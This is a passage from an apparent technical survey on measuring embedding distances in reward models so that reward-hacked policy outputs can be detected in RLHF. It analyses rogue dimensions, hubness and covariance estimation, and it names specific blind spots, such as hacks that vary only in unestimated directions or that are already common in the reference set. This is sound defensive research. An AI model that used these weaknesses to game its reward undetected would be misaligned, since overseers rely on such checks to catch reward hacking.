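| Test | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Images, network trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Genome sequences, network trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| User requests, pretrained BERT | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| User requests, fine-tuned BERT | 97.9% | 97.6% |
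| Genome sequences, fine-tuned BERT | 55.9% | 72.0% |

For user requests, the advantage of the subtraction disappeared after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share. Since reward training is brief, a reward model may keep more of those features and gain more from the subtraction. In the genome test, the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1% as the network trained for longer, while the classifier's accuracy improved. A developer who chooses a reward model checkpoint by its accuracy could therefore get a worse distance measure.

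#### Results on generated text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted the score to models that write text, which have no classes. They averaged the last-layer states over the input tokens and, separately, over the output tokens. Their summarisation model was trained on BBC articles, and they fitted the familiar distribution to 10,000 of these articles and their reference summaries. They fitted the background distribution to 10,000 general web documents and the model's summaries of them. The table gives the same probability as before for four other sources of text.

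| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, plain | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output, plain | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output, perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |

Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output, did worst on every source. The relative distance helped most with inputs from other news publishers. In translation, it scored worse than chance on legal texts (0.389 on inputs and 0.355 on outputs). These texts shared many words with the training data.

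A test of quality is more relevant to reward models. People rated the model's summaries from 1 to 5, and the study compared these ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation. Across all sources, the relative output distance had a correlation of 0.385 with quality, which means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 69% of pairs correctly. Among BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.053, or about 53% of pairs. The distance helped identify the kinds of article that the model summarised badly, but it was almost no help in finding bad summaries of familiar articles. Perplexity did better on BBC articles, with a correlation of 0.256, and adding the distance and perplexity rankings gave 0.415 across all sources.

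#### Which background to subtract

These results also show that subtracting a background doesn't automatically remove the topic's effect on the score. With general web text as the background, the relative score was better at detecting unfamiliar topics, because the web covers them and the reference set doesn't. To remove that effect, the background has to contain responses of varied quality to the same prompts as the reference set.

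The table applies both kinds of background to the example above. The topic-matched background has the same variance as the reference set in topic and four times the variance in how responses are written. The web background has four times the reference set's variance in everything. All the distributions have the same mean.

| Response | Plain squared distance | Same prompt | Minus topic-matched background | Minus web background |
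|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, common topic | 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Padded answer, common topic | 200 | 150 | 112.5 | 150 |
| Ordinary answer, fishing quotas | 450 | 50 | 37.5 | 337.5 |

If a topic-matched background is no more varied than the reference set in some respect, such as formatting, the two distances cancel in that respect, and a response with unfamiliar formatting could go unnoticed.

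### Final token or average, last layer or earlier

A reward head usually reads the last layer's state at the response's final token. The bound on the head's error applies to the vector that the head multiplies by its weights. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which adds a reward head to a language model, tried three functions between the final token's state and the head: no change, a linear layer followed by a tanh, and a small feed-forward network followed by a tanh. With a tanh, the bound's width should be computed from the tanh's output, where every coordinate is between −1 and 1. But inputs of 5 and 50 both give almost exactly 1, so a distance measured there would not show how extreme the 50 was.

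Some reward models have no fixed head weights. ArmoRM, one of two models that *reward-lens* (2026) examines, scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. A width computed for fixed weights would not account for a poor choice of weights on an unfamiliar prompt.

Averaging the states over all tokens gives a vector that describes the whole text, including parts that the final token's state has lost. But a false 20-token sentence in a 400-token answer shifts the average by only one twentieth of its effect on those tokens, while repetition affects most of the answer and shifts the average much more. Short answers also tend to lie farther from the center. If token states varied independently, an average over 50 tokens would have eight times the variance of an average over 400. If the average includes the prompt, a 300-token question gets three quarters of the weight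 when the answer has 100 tokens, which makes the topic problem worse.

Most evidence on layers comes from tests of how well they encode preferences. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) compared layers of reward models and found that the top layer consistently represented preferences best. Huang and colleagues found a similar trend in Llama 3, a language model. They took 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses, averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and compared every pair of responses at five layers from the 6th to the 30th. Responses with the same label were more similar than responses with different labels, and the gap widened with depth. Because all 19,900 pairs come from the same 200 responses, they are weaker evidence than 19,900 independent pairs would be.

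Other results support looking at earlier layers as well as the last. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) used LASSO regression to relate the gain in reward to the distance between activations at each of 16 layers, and only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient. However, it tested only one pair of small models, and LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and set the others to zero. Neighbouring layers are usually highly correlated, so a zero coefficient doesn't mean that a layer carries no information.

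*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged Llama 3.1's hidden states over each solution to a mathematics problem and reduced the averages to 50 dimensions. A linear classifier then recognised correct solutions about 80% of the time at every layer.

These tests used labels to find the direction that separates good from bad responses. An embedding distance uses no labels and scales every direction by its spread, so a layer that works very well for a probe can work poorly for a distance. The last layer is the natural choice for estimating the head's error. An earlier layer may still distinguish invented citations from real ones when the last layer no longer does, but a large distance there could also come from a feature that the reward ignores. Yu and colleagues' use of the tenth layer as a target shows that an intermediate layer can help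 in practice.

### The policy's own hidden states

Huang and colleagues also measured similarity in the policy instead of the reward model. For each of 100 prompts, they hand-sorted responses from training into eight hacked and eight normal ones, then averaged each response's last-layer states. The average similarity was 0.67 among hacked responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups.

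Each comparison uses responses to one prompt, so the topic can't explain the gap, but a shared template might. In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, the reward model had learned to favour apologies and the policy kept producing them. Near-identical apologies would look similar to each other and unlike normal answers. The test also lacks the same measurement from the reward model, so it doesn't show that the policy's states are the better place to measure.

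The R2M method feeds the policy's states into the reward model through an extra attention layer instead of computing a distance. It updates that layer and the reward model's head throughout training. With Llama 3, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the head, without the policy's states, gave 31.0%, so the states probably account for a little over half of the gain.

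Without any updating, the policy's states lowered the win rate to 24.4%, about as much as random noise did (25.4%). The reward model couldn't use these states until it had been trained to do so. A distance computed from them would likewise need its own reference set and covariance, and it would not be directly linked to the reward head's error.

None of these studies compared reference sets or layers by how well the resulting distances predict a reward model's errors. The table therefore combines their findings with the reasoning above.

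| Choice | Detects | Misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data, chosen and rejected | Responses unlike those the reward model trained on | Errors in the labels |
| Chosen responses only | Responses unlike those people preferred | Treats familiar bad answers as unfamiliar |
| SFT responses | How far the policy has moved | Gaps in the preference data that the SFT model's own answers fall into; flags improvements |
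| Other responses to the same prompt | Odd answers, whatever the topic | Unfamiliar questions; flags variety on open-ended prompts |
| Relative distance, web background | Unfamiliar topics | Bad answers on familiar topics |
| Relative distance, topic-matched background | Odd answers, whatever the topic | Oddities along directions where the background varies no more than the reference set |
| Last layer, final token | Possible errors in the head's weights | Differences that the network has already merged |
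| Last layer, average over tokens | Changes that run through the whole answer, such as repetition | A single false sentence |
| Earlier layers | Some differences that the last layer has lost | Flags features that don't affect the reward |
| Policy's hidden states | Hacking patterns and changes in the policy | Errors in the reward head; references go stale as the policy trains |

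## Whether distances between transformer embeddings mean anything

After choosing the reference responses and the layer, a developer still has to check how distances behave in that layer. Transformer embeddings tend to point in similar directions, and a few of their coordinates are far larger than the rest. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points can also be the nearest neighbours of many others. Each effect can change which responses look unfamiliar. Researchers have studied these effects in language models or in general data, but there is very little evidence on reward models.

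### Embeddings that point the same way

Isotropic vectors point evenly in all directions, so the cosine similarity of two random ones averages 0. Transformer embeddings are usually anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones have a high similarity. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average similarity between randomly chosen words. In the 12-layer GPT-2, it was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth and nearly 1 in the last. BERT's embeddings were also anisotropic, though less so in the last layer than in the second-to-last.

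A high cosine similarity therefore means little without a baseline. If a word's embeddings in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95, but those of random words average 0.99, the word's own uses are less alike than unrelated words. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity between random words from every measurement.

Centring, which subtracts the mean embedding from every vector, is another remedy. The embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. If the mean is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity becomes −1. The Euclidean distance between them stays 2, because subtracting the same vector from both embeddings doesn't change the difference between them.

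*Pessimism's Paradox* measured the reward-model distance that this affects most clearly, the cosine distance of uncentred embeddings from a centroid. It fell from about 0.175 to 0.163 as β rose. An embedding can be split into a part along the centroid and a part at right angles to it, and the fall in distance means that the ratio of the second part to the first fell from about 0.69 to 0.65. The responses may have moved closer to the training data, but the distance would fall by the same amount if the part along the centroid grew by 5% and nothing else changed. Comparing centred embeddings would distinguish the two explanations.

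*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) treats the cone as useful, on the hypothesis that familiar queries stay inside it and that leaving it is a sign of unreliable predictions. This hypothesis is compatible with centring, since a response that leaves the cone is also far from the mean.

### A few very large coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high similarities. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

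cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is a sum with one term per coordinate. "All Bark and No Bite" (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In four transformers with 768 coordinates each, one to three coordinates supplied most of the total. The paper calls these rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, a single coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

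The table shows results for one late layer of each transformer and for GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector. The last column gives how much of the variation in similarity between pairs remains after the three largest contributors are removed.

| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
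| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | 15% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 95% |

The last column matters most for an outlier score. In these layers, removing three of the 768 coordinates almost completely changed which pairs were most alike. A large, constant coordinate would have raised all the similarities but barely changed their order.

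Euclidean distance ignores a coordinate's average value and depends only on its spread. In GPT-2's last layer, distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explained 33% of the variation in the full distances. They explained 99% in BERT's last layer, so a large coordinate need not distort Euclidean distance. The paper also reports Euclidean results for RoBERTa and XLNet, but they are identical to the cosine results in every layer, so one set is probably a copying error.

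#### An example with three coordinates

Suppose the reference embeddings have three uncorrelated coordinates with means of (20, 10, 0) and standard deviations of (10, 1, 1). The first coordinate is the rogue one. The table compares two new responses with the reference mean. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

| New response | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance after standardising |
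|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (5, 10, 0) | 15 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| B, at (20, 10, 5) | 5 | 0.02 | 5 |

By the first two measures, A is the more unfamiliar response. But A is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on the first coordinate. If the coordinates were normally distributed, about 13% of ordinary responses would be at least that far out. B is five standard deviations from the mean on the third coordinate, which would happen less than once in a million responses. Standardising the coordinates therefore makes B the more unfamiliar response. Mahalanobis distance is also 1.5 for A and 5 for B, because it already divides by the spread.

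#### What rogue dimensions respond to

Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the text. This affects whether to use the final token's embedding or an average over all tokens. If every response ends with the same end marker, a coordinate that responds to punctuation should vary little at the final token. In an average, it would vary with how many full stops the response contains, so an answer written in short sentences could look unfamiliar.

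They also tested corrections by comparing the embedding similarity of word pairs with human judgements on four datasets. Standardising worked best and improved almost every layer. Centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance. All-but-the-top, which centres the embeddings and removes the few directions of greatest variance, gave poor results in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

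Removing directions from the distance calculation is also risky for a reward model. The reward head still multiplies the removed coordinates by its weights, so a policy could raise its reward along one of them without increasing the distance.

### Current language models and what their outliers do

Larger and newer models also have outlier coordinates. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size was among the top 1% of all activations in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had 12.

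To test whether the outliers carried useful information, the researchers set them to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next word correctly. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 41.8%. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers kept only the outliers, Llama 3 mostly predicted very common tokens, such as "in" and the comma. The outliers seem to push the model towards frequent words by a nearly constant amount, which the other coordinates override when the context calls for a rarer word.

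This differs from Timkey and van Schijndel's result that GPT-2 and XLNet behaved almost the same without their rogue dimensions. The two studies used different models and definitions. The newer one also found exceptions, such as the 13-billion-parameter OPT, which lost only 0.2 points of accuracy without its outliers.

Macocco and colleagues traced the outliers to fixed weights. In Llama 3, the outliers line up with the main directions of the matrix that produces the last block's output. In several other models, large weights or biases in the final normalisation layer also contribute. In Pythia, which has public training checkpoints, many outliers appeared early in training, after about 3,000 to 4,000 steps, but only 11 of the 38 present at step 4,000 were still outliers at the end.

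A reward model has a reward head in place of the layer that predicts words, so it no longer needs a push towards frequent words. The outlier dimensions probably remain, though, because reward training is brief and starts from the language model's weights. They could then affect the reward, but they vary so much among ordinary responses that the preference data have a good chance of correcting a wrong head weight on them. Nobody seems to have published a count of outlier dimensions in a reward model, although this requires only the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the reference set.

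#### Effects that standardising does not remove

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found coordinates 10 to 100 times the median size in every transformer it examined, including two Llama 3 models. It points out that each block divides its input by a scale computed from all the coordinates, so a very large coordinate dominates it. Suppose one coordinate is 100 and the other 4,095 have a typical size of 1. If the large coordinate rises to 120, all the others come out of the division 13% smaller than before. Standardising the result cannot fully undo this, because the amount of shrinkage differs between responses.

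Earlier layers have another kind of outlier, called massive activations. Macocco and colleagues describe these as about 1,000 times the average size, limited to particular positions or tokens, and most prominent in the middle layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) links such outliers to the attention mechanism. Massive activations can distort an average over tokens. If one token in each response has a value of 1,000 on some coordinate and the rest are near zero, the average is 20 for a 50-token response and 2.5 for a 400-token one. The coordinate then depends on length, so very short responses would look unfamiliar.

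Outlier coordinates could also affect the prediction error that Yu and colleagues use as a penalty, because it sums squared differences over a hidden state's coordinates. Unless the coordinates are standardised first, the largest ones can account for most of the error.

### Concentrated distances and hubs

Even if all coordinates have the same spread, distances between high-dimensional embeddings can be nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. Suppose embeddings have 4,096 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their distance from the mean averages 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and two random embeddings are about 90.5 apart. If the reference set contains 200,000 embeddings, the closest one to a new embedding is still about 87 away, only 4% closer than average. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*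 (2025) notes that when distances are this similar, a small amount of noise is likely to change which points are closest.

Hubness is related to it. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, count how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points:

N(x) = number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours

The average of N is always k, because every point has k neighbours. A hub has a much larger N, and an antihub appears on few lists or none.

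Suppose a reference set has one point at the origin and one at distance 10 along each of 100 axes. Each of those 100 points is 10 from the origin and 14.1 from the other 99, so the origin is the nearest neighbour of all 100. On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others. If a new response lies at distance 10 along a 101st axis, its nearest-neighbour distance is also 10, so this score doesn't flag it. Mahalanobis distance would flag it, because the reference set doesn't vary in that direction.

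Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and measured the skewness of N with k = 5. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few points have very large values.

| Coordinates | Uniform data | Normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

The hubs were the points closest to the mean. With 4,096 normally distributed coordinates, a point two standard deviations closer to the mean than usual is on average 89.5 from the others instead of 90.5. That difference is roughly as large as the spread of the distances (about 0.9), so the central point appears on many more nearest-neighbour lists. In clustered data, hubs tend to lie near the centres of the clusters.

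Real data usually have fewer hubs than you would expect from their number of coordinates. Across 50 real datasets, the skewness of N had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in the data. A reward model's embedding with 4,096 coordinates may have a far smaller intrinsic dimension. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) found a skewness of 0.99 in one model's embeddings of words describing piano performances, which fell to 0.88 after a correction for hubness.

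#### What hubs do to an outlier score

Antihubs, the points that appear in few nearest-neighbour lists, cause the more direct problem. They are far from the mean and from almost every other point, so the distance to their k-th nearest neighbour is large. Radovanović and colleagues scored uniform random points, none of which is a true outlier, by distance to the fifth nearest neighbour. The gap between the highest and lowest scores widened as the number of coordinates rose to 100. They warn that high dimension alone can create "artificial" outliers.

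How much hubness matters depends on how the distance is used. If a developer sets the threshold so that 5% of held-out familiar responses exceed it, hubness affects which responses exceed it but not how many. A penalty proportional to the distance has no threshold, so it would still lower the rewards of ordinary responses that lie far from a cluster's centre.

Hubs can also make a response look familiar. A new response near the centre of a cluster has many moderately close neighbours, even if none of them resembles it in content. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* calls hubs that arise only from distance concentration nuisance hubs, because they may not be close to their neighbours in any meaningful sense. However, according to *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024), hubs speed up approximate neighbour search, which a developer would probably use with a large reference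 set.

### What each correction repairs

The table lists the common corrections and the scores that already include them.

| Correction | What it repairs | Scores that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Centring: subtract the reference mean | A direction shared by all embeddings | Mahalanobis distance; confidence width built from differences |
| Standardising: also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Rogue dimensions | Mahalanobis distance |
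| Whitening: also remove correlations | Large spread along any direction, not just along single coordinates | Mahalanobis distance; confidence width, roughly |
| Normalising length: divide each vector by its length | Differences in length; also hubs, if done after centring | Cosine distance; Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance |
| Local scaling: divide by the usual distance between nearby points | Differences in density; some hubs | Local outlier factor, in a similar form |

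Mahalanobis distance covers the first three, which may help explain why it separated hacked responses in InfoRM's latent space when Euclidean and cosine distance did not. Standardising the coordinates beforehand would leave Mahalanobis distance unchanged but would change the confidence width, because the ridge adds the same amount in every direction and so affects coordinates with small values more. The published width is also measured from zero, without centring the embeddings.

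#### Whitening and its cost

Whitening finds outliers that standardising misses. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean after standardising. After whitening, (2, 2) is 2.0 from the mean and (2, −2) is 28 from it, because reference responses almost never have a high value on one coordinate and a low one on the other.

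The drawback of whitening is that it enlarges every direction in which the reference set hardly varies, whether the small differences there carry information or are noise. In the earlier example of a response at 0.01 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001, the Mahalanobis distance was 10, but the head's weight in that direction would have to be wrong by 100 to change the reward by one point. The large distance is useful only if training has compressed an important difference into a tiny range. The ridge in the confidence width limits the enlargement. Estimating the spread from too few responses makes the problem worse.

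Rounding is one source of such noise. Macocco and colleagues ran Llama 3 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 20, that format has steps of 0.125, so rounding can move a value by up to 0.06. Suppose a developer computes the reference embeddings in 32 bits and finds that a coordinate near 20 has a standard deviation of 0.01. Scoring new responses in 16 bits could then put ordinary ones six standard deviations from the mean on that coordinate. Using the same format for the reference embeddings and the new responses avoids this mismatch.

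Whitening embeddings before a nearest-neighbour search may also increase hubness. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values within each coordinate, which removes correlations and raises the intrinsic dimension. In one dataset with 216 coordinates, hubness, measured by skewness, rose from 0.83 to 5.49. Whitening also removes correlations, and it gives all directions equal variance, so it may have a similar effect. Standardising the coordinates fixes rogue dimensions but keeps the correlations, so it is the safer choice before a neighbour search.

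#### Length and local density

Normalising length helps with hubs only if the embeddings are centred first. Hubs form because some points are closer to the mean than others, and dividing centred embeddings by their length puts them all at the same distance from the original mean. This is probably why cosine distance produced strong hubs on uniform data between 0 and 1, which is not centred, but not on normal data centred at zero. Sun and colleagues normalise without centring, so their score can keep both the hubs and the effect of a shared direction. Centring first would be easy to test on a reward model, although any normalisation discards the length that the reward depends on.

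Local scaling compares a distance with what is usual nearby. One simple version for an outlier score is

scaled score(e) = (distance from e to its k-th neighbour) / (average of the same distance for e's neighbours)

Suppose short coding answers lie about 1 apart and stories about 5 apart. A new coding answer at distance 3 gets a scaled score of 3, while a new story at distance 5 gets 1. Without scaling, the story would look more unfamiliar. However, scaling can make a distant response look ordinary if the nearest reference response is isolated. If that reference response is 10 from its own neighbours, a new response 10 away from it gets a score of about 1 with k = 1.

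Packages such as *scikit-hubness* (2019) measure hubness and offer several ways to reduce it. The image results give little reason to expect a large gain from local scaling, since local outlier factor did far worse than plain neighbour distance. A developer could therefore compute N for a sample of the reference set and check whether its skewness is closer to 1 or to 19 before correcting for hubs.

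## Whether the covariance can be estimated from the data at hand

Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the reference set in every direction, so computing it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a developer has to estimate from a limited number of responses. The inverse gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimated variance, so a small error in the covariance can cause a large error in the distance.

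### Too few responses

The sample covariance of n reference responses has non-zero variance in at most n − 1 directions. With 2,000 responses and 4,096 coordinates, at least 2,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so the covariance has no inverse and the distance is undefined. Software often substitutes a pseudoinverse, which ignores those directions, so a hacked response that differs from the reference mean only in those directions gets a distance of zero.

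With more responses than coordinates, the inverse exists but is distorted. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of S, which are the estimated variances along its principal directions, then spread over approximately this range, named after Marchenko and Pastur:

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

For d/n = 0.5, the eigenvalues of S range from about 0.09 to 2.9, although every true eigenvalue is 1. Inverting S therefore multiplies squared deviations by almost 12 along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue and by about a third along the direction with the largest. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2012) describes the general pattern: the largest sample eigenvalues are systematically too high and the smallest too low. This happens because the principal directions of S include those in which the sample happened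 to vary least.

| Responses, for 4,096 coordinates | d/n | Estimated variances when the truth is 1 | Average squared distance of new responses, relative to the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.11 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 2.0 |
| 4,551 | 0.9 | 0.003 to 3.80 | 10 |

### Ordinary new responses look too far away

If embeddings are normally distributed and the true covariance is known, the squared distance of an ordinary response follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d. With an estimated covariance it follows Hotelling's distribution instead. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts*, which is about monitoring industrial production, gives the formula for a new observation:

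D² ~ [d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d))] × F(d, n − d)

where F is the F-distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. The mean of D² is therefore

d(n² − 1) / (n(n − d − 2))

With 128 coordinates and 1,000 reference responses, the mean squared Mahalanobis distance of a new ordinary response is 147. A chi-squared test at the 1% level flags everything above 168, but the correct threshold is about 197. The next table shows the share of ordinary responses that the chi-squared test flags. InfoRM's Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of a policy's responses that such a test flags, so its baseline would be these rates instead of 1%.

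| Reference responses, for 128 coordinates | Mean squared distance of new responses | Share flagged at the nominal 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 173 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 147 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 137 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 130 | 1.4% |

A full last layer does much worse. With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 responses, the mean is 6,940, while the chi-squared threshold is about 4,310, so the test flags practically every ordinary response. Even 200,000 reference responses leave a false alarm rate of about 9%. The excess in the mean is roughly d²/n, and the chi-squared distribution has a standard deviation of √(2d), so the excess in standard deviations is about

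d^1.5 / (1.4n)

Keeping it below a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 10,000 responses for 128 coordinates and 1.9 million for 4,096.

A developer who checks the test on the reference set won't notice the problem, because S fits those responses too well. *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T 2 Statistic*, by Williams, Woodall and colleagues, gives the distribution for points that helped to estimate the covariance, a scaled beta with mean d(n − 1)/n. With 128 coordinates and 1,000 responses, the reference responses average 127.9 and the test flags only about 0.6% of them. With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 responses, the reference responses average 4,096 and new ones 6,940. A plot of the two groups would then show a clear gap even if the policy had not changed.

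#### Ranking suffers less than the test

Many uses of a distance depend only on how it ranks the responses. Suppose a response shifts by δ true standard deviations in some direction. With an estimated covariance, its average squared distance rises by about δ²/(1 − d/n), while the standard deviation of the squared distance among ordinary responses grows to about √(2d)/(1 − d/n)^1.5. Relative to that standard deviation, the rise is √(1 − d/n) times as large as it would be with the true covariance. For d = 4,096 coordinates and n = 10,000 responses, this factor is 0.77, so the ranking is still useful even though the chi-squared test fails completely. At d/n = 0.9, the factor is 0.32.

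Relative Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive to sampling error than the plain distance. It subtracts one distance from another so that their random variation cancels, but the two covariances are estimated separately and have different errors. If the true covariances are equal and each estimate uses n responses, the variance of the difference is 2d/n times the variance of the plain distance, so at d/n = 0.5 the subtraction removes none of the random variation. In the earlier example with 1,000 uninformative directions, estimating each covariance from 10,000 samples, as Ren and colleagues did for their summarisation model, leaves a standard deviation of about 23 instead of zero.

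The confidence width doesn't have this problem if M includes all the training data. M describes the data the head was trained on and doesn't estimate the covariance of a larger population, so where M shows poor coverage, the head's weight is in fact uncertain. On average, a new response gets a larger width than a training response because the head fits the training responses better. The error appears only when a developer computes M from a sample of the preference data and treats that sample as the full dataset.

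### Pairs of responses and heavy tails

These calculations assume independent responses, but two responses to one prompt share a topic and usually a language. Let ρ be the share of the variance along some direction that comes from the prompt. If the embeddings are normally distributed and each prompt has k responses, the n responses determine the variance along that direction only as precisely as this many independent ones:

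effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

If the correlation ρ between responses to the same prompt is 0.8, the 200,000 responses in 100,000 preference pairs are equivalent to about 122,000 independent responses for estimating the covariance. Along a direction that depends only on the prompt, they are equivalent to 100,000, the number of prompts. The loss is much greater when a developer samples many SFT responses per prompt. At ρ = 0.8, 10,000 responses drawn from 625 prompts, 16 from each, are equivalent to about 940 independent ones. The covariance of 4,096 coordinates may still have an inverse, but it is estimated from only 625 prompts, so responses to new prompts will tend to look too distant. There seems to be no published measurement of ρ for a reward model.

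The covariance of responses around their own prompt's average avoids the topic but has a sample size problem of its own. From N pairs of SFT responses it is

W = (1/2N) × sum over pairs of (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ

Each pair of responses gives one independent difference, so 10,000 responses give 5,000. If the embedding has 4,096 coordinates, squared distances computed with a covariance estimated from those differences average about 5.5 times their correct value.

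*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* argues that its distance penalty is equivalent to pessimism about the reward head. The proof takes the covariance of differences between chosen and rejected responses to be about twice the covariance of SFT responses, which is true if the two responses in a pair are independent draws. If they share a fraction ρ of their variance in some direction, the factor in that direction is 2(1 − ρ) instead of 2. At ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.4, so the comparisons contain a fifth of the information that the proof assumes, and the correct confidence width is √5, or about 2.2, times as large. A bottleneck may remove much of the information about topic, which would make ρ smaller and the assumption more accurate.

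#### Heavy tails

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. Suppose 128-dimensional embeddings follow a multivariate t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which is similar to a normal distribution except that each response has its own overall scale. Even if the covariance is known exactly, about 19% of ordinary responses exceed the chi-squared threshold of 168, which is meant to flag 1%. The mean squared distance is still 128, but the median is about 88, and the threshold would have to be near 700 to flag only 1%.

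*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) defends the normal distribution as a default because it makes the fewest assumptions for a given mean and covariance, but acknowledges evidence that embeddings are sometimes not normally distributed. This is a fair reason to use Mahalanobis distance as a score, though it doesn't justify the chi-squared threshold, which depends on the tails of the distribution.

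Extreme responses can also hide other ones. Suppose 1,000 reference responses have variance 1 in some direction, and one more lies at 50. The estimated variance rises to about 3.5, so a new response at 5 now appears to be 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. The effect is stronger if several reference responses share a fault. If a fraction f of the reference set has shifted by the same large amount, the squared distance of the shifted responses along that direction can never exceed

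(1 − f) / f

however large the shift is. If 5% of the SFT responses already contain a certain hack, that hack can never lie more than √19, or 4.4, standard deviations out. If half of them contain it, the limit is 1. Williams and colleagues describe the same effect in industrial data: with the ordinary covariance, a lasting shift near the middle of the data becomes harder to detect as it grows. They study a covariance built from differences between successive measurements, which avoids this but does not work well for isolated outliers.

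### What each remedy loses

The usual remedies replace S with a more stable matrix. In this example, half the directions have a true variance of 1.99 and half have 0.01, so the average is 1. A hacked response lies 1 unit from the mean along one of the low-variance directions, which is 10 standard deviations and adds 100 to its squared distance. The table shows how much of that 100 remains under each remedy. Its figures leave out sampling errors in S, except where they affect the amount of shrinkage.

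| Method | Covariance or squared distance | Contribution of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| True covariance | Σ | 100 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | S + λI | 9 |
| Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, d/n = 0.5 | (1 − α)S + αsI | 3 |
| Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, d/n = 0.01 | the same | 50 |
| Principal components, keeping the high-variance half | t₁²/l₁ + … + tₖ²/lₖ | 0 |
| Diagonal, if the low-variance direction is a single coordinate | (e₁ − μ₁)²/s₁² + … | 100 |
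| Diagonal, if it is the difference between two coordinates | the same | 1 |

Here I is the identity matrix, s is the average variance of the coordinates, t is the response's position along a principal component relative to the mean, and l is that component's variance.

#### Ridge and shrinkage

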